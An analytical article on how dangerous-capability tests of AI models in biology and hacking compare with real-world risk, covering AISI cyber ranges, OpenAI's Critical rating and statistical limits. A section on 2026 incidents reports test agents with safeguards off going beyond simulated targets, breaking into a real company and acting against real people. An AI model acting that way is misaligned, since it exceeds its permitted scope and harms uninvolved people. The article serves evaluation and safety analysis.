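Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company accepted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Trials with beginners have informed such decisions before. According to Zhang and colleagues, notable gains in Anthropic's own trials on acquiring a biological weapon contributed to its stricter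 safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

A trial in which beginners follow an established procedure provides little evidence about CB-2, because someone trying to make something new would need help with judgement, such as deciding what to do after an experiment fails. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested this kind of judgement on harmless tasks in *LabBench*, a preprint from a start-up. They took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the scoring criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

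The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although they often showed that they had the knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed easily, which lowers scores by design. They also graded agents against the laboratory's actual decisions, which may not have been the only sensible choices.

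Older tests may also use evidence that is too clear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks, argues that benchmarks built on figures chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. A model that reads a published chart correctly might still misread a blurred image from a failed experiment.

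### From hacking puzzles to simulated networks

Hacking tests have moved towards realism faster than biology tests. Many began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model finds a weakness in a small, self-contained system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later added ranges, simulated networks where a model must complete a long chain of steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag exercise before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

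AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours to complete. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second AISI range, which no model had done before, in three of ten.

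With ten attempts, a score of three is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and a score of six with 26% to 88%. The rise from three to six could be partly luck, or it could reflect a very small improvement at each step. If the steps were independent and a model had one chance at each, finishing 30% of the time would require a 96.3% success rate per step, and finishing 60% of the time would require 98.4%. A suite of short exercises could easily miss that two-point difference, even though it doubles the rate of complete attacks.

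The short exercises did identify the strongest models, but no one could have worked out from a pass rate of about 70% how often those models could complete a whole attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 50%. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were also the only models that had finished The Last Ones.

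AISI also calculates time horizons from its short exercises. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, using an 80% success rate, which is growth of almost six times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

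The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which used METR's method and ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But AISI's suite has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can calculate a horizon for the newest models only because it caps their computing budget at a fairly low level, which understates what they can do.

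### When the range fights back a little

The Last Ones has no defenders and few defensive tools, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in all 11 runs that weren't cut short. The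 older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

This is strong evidence of a jump in ability, but the range went from impossible to saturated within about one generation of models. A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts could still have a true success rate as low as 74%.

A setup error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so the range didn't fully test whether they could get in from outside. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences between the range and a real company's network. The range had automatic protection but no security team to respond, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. It was also small, with no cloud services and no real users.

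Some of these differences could make real networks easier to attack. Many companies have old, forgotten systems, and Zero Energy had none. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI review the design, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But the centre's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

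### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already stated, when it released Astra in September, that the model met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under its policy, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August, before the release, OpenAI had written that it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach this level.

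The August statement required only that the tests no longer gave good grounds for saying the model was below the line. The September statement is a positive claim about well-protected systems, so it needs evidence from similar systems. A range such as Zero Energy supports the second condition better than the first, because it simulates one organisation and the first condition concerns many real systems.

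Tests on real products give a more mixed result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks that use current commercial software and hardware, with no planted weakness. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. The improvement is large, but anyone who had seen only Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy would have expected it to do much better.

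An ordinary user would also get less from Astra than AISI did, because AISI tested it with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Critical rating describes what the model can do, so the strength of its safeguards has to be tested separately.

### What the 2026 breaches add

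Some evidence about real systems came from accidents. In 2026, AI agents in several organisations' hacking tests went beyond the simulated targets and acted against real ones. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI had its own incident while comparing two ranges. It had given agents live internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents took sustained action against real people, which was never part of their task.

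These incidents show that at least some hacking ability carries over from tests to the outside world, but not how often an attack would succeed. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, and OpenAI reports 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Dividing the events by the runs wouldn't give a success rate, because one run could produce several events, an event needn't be a successful break-in, and nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets or counted their failed attempts.

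The conditions were also unplanned. The agents had their cyber safeguards switched off, and they chose targets that happened to be within reach, which may have been easy ones. Still, the incidents show that a model that fails against a hardened network may still be able to do damage elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, yet it was able to act outside a test.

AISI also ran a planned two-week trial on something closer to a real system. Its staff used several models to look for security faults in a copy of its own research platform. AISI reports that they found several faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is better evidence than an accident because AISI chose the target and checked the faults. But people directed the search, so the trial shows what a skilled team can do with models rather than what models can do alone.

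### Why the two fields may differ

Written biology tests overstated how much the 2025 models could help a beginner in a laboratory. In hacking, the main error was to underestimate the models. AISI's early trend understated how fast they would improve, and they solved its hardest cyber range sooner than its experts expected. The ranges may still overstate how well models would do against an organisation with active defenders, since none of the ranges AISI has published tests this.

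Faster feedback may explain some of this contrast, because a hacking agent can retry a failed step within seconds. Suppose it has a 10% chance of getting a difficult step right on each independent try. It would succeed 27% of the time with three tries and 99.5% of the time with 50. A person growing cells may wait days for each result, so eight weeks might leave time for only a few tries at the same step.

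Training may add to the contrast. A model that practises on graded hacking tasks works on the same kind of machine an attacker would target, but practising on written biology questions gives it no laboratory experience. Improvement in test scores could therefore overstate improvement in the real task more in biology than in hacking.

Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the laboratory trial measured what people could do with a model's help, while the ranges measured what models could do by themselves. AISI didn't test how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, and the laboratory trial didn't let a model run the equipment. Letting a model run it might have removed the beginner's mistakes and some of the delay.

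The advantage of quick feedback may also be smaller against a defended network, where one wrong guess might raise an alarm and end the attack. An agent that needs 50 tries to get through a step would have to keep nearly all of its mistakes from being noticed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that the models available by June left warning signs when they faced defences, and that their results varied widely from run to run.
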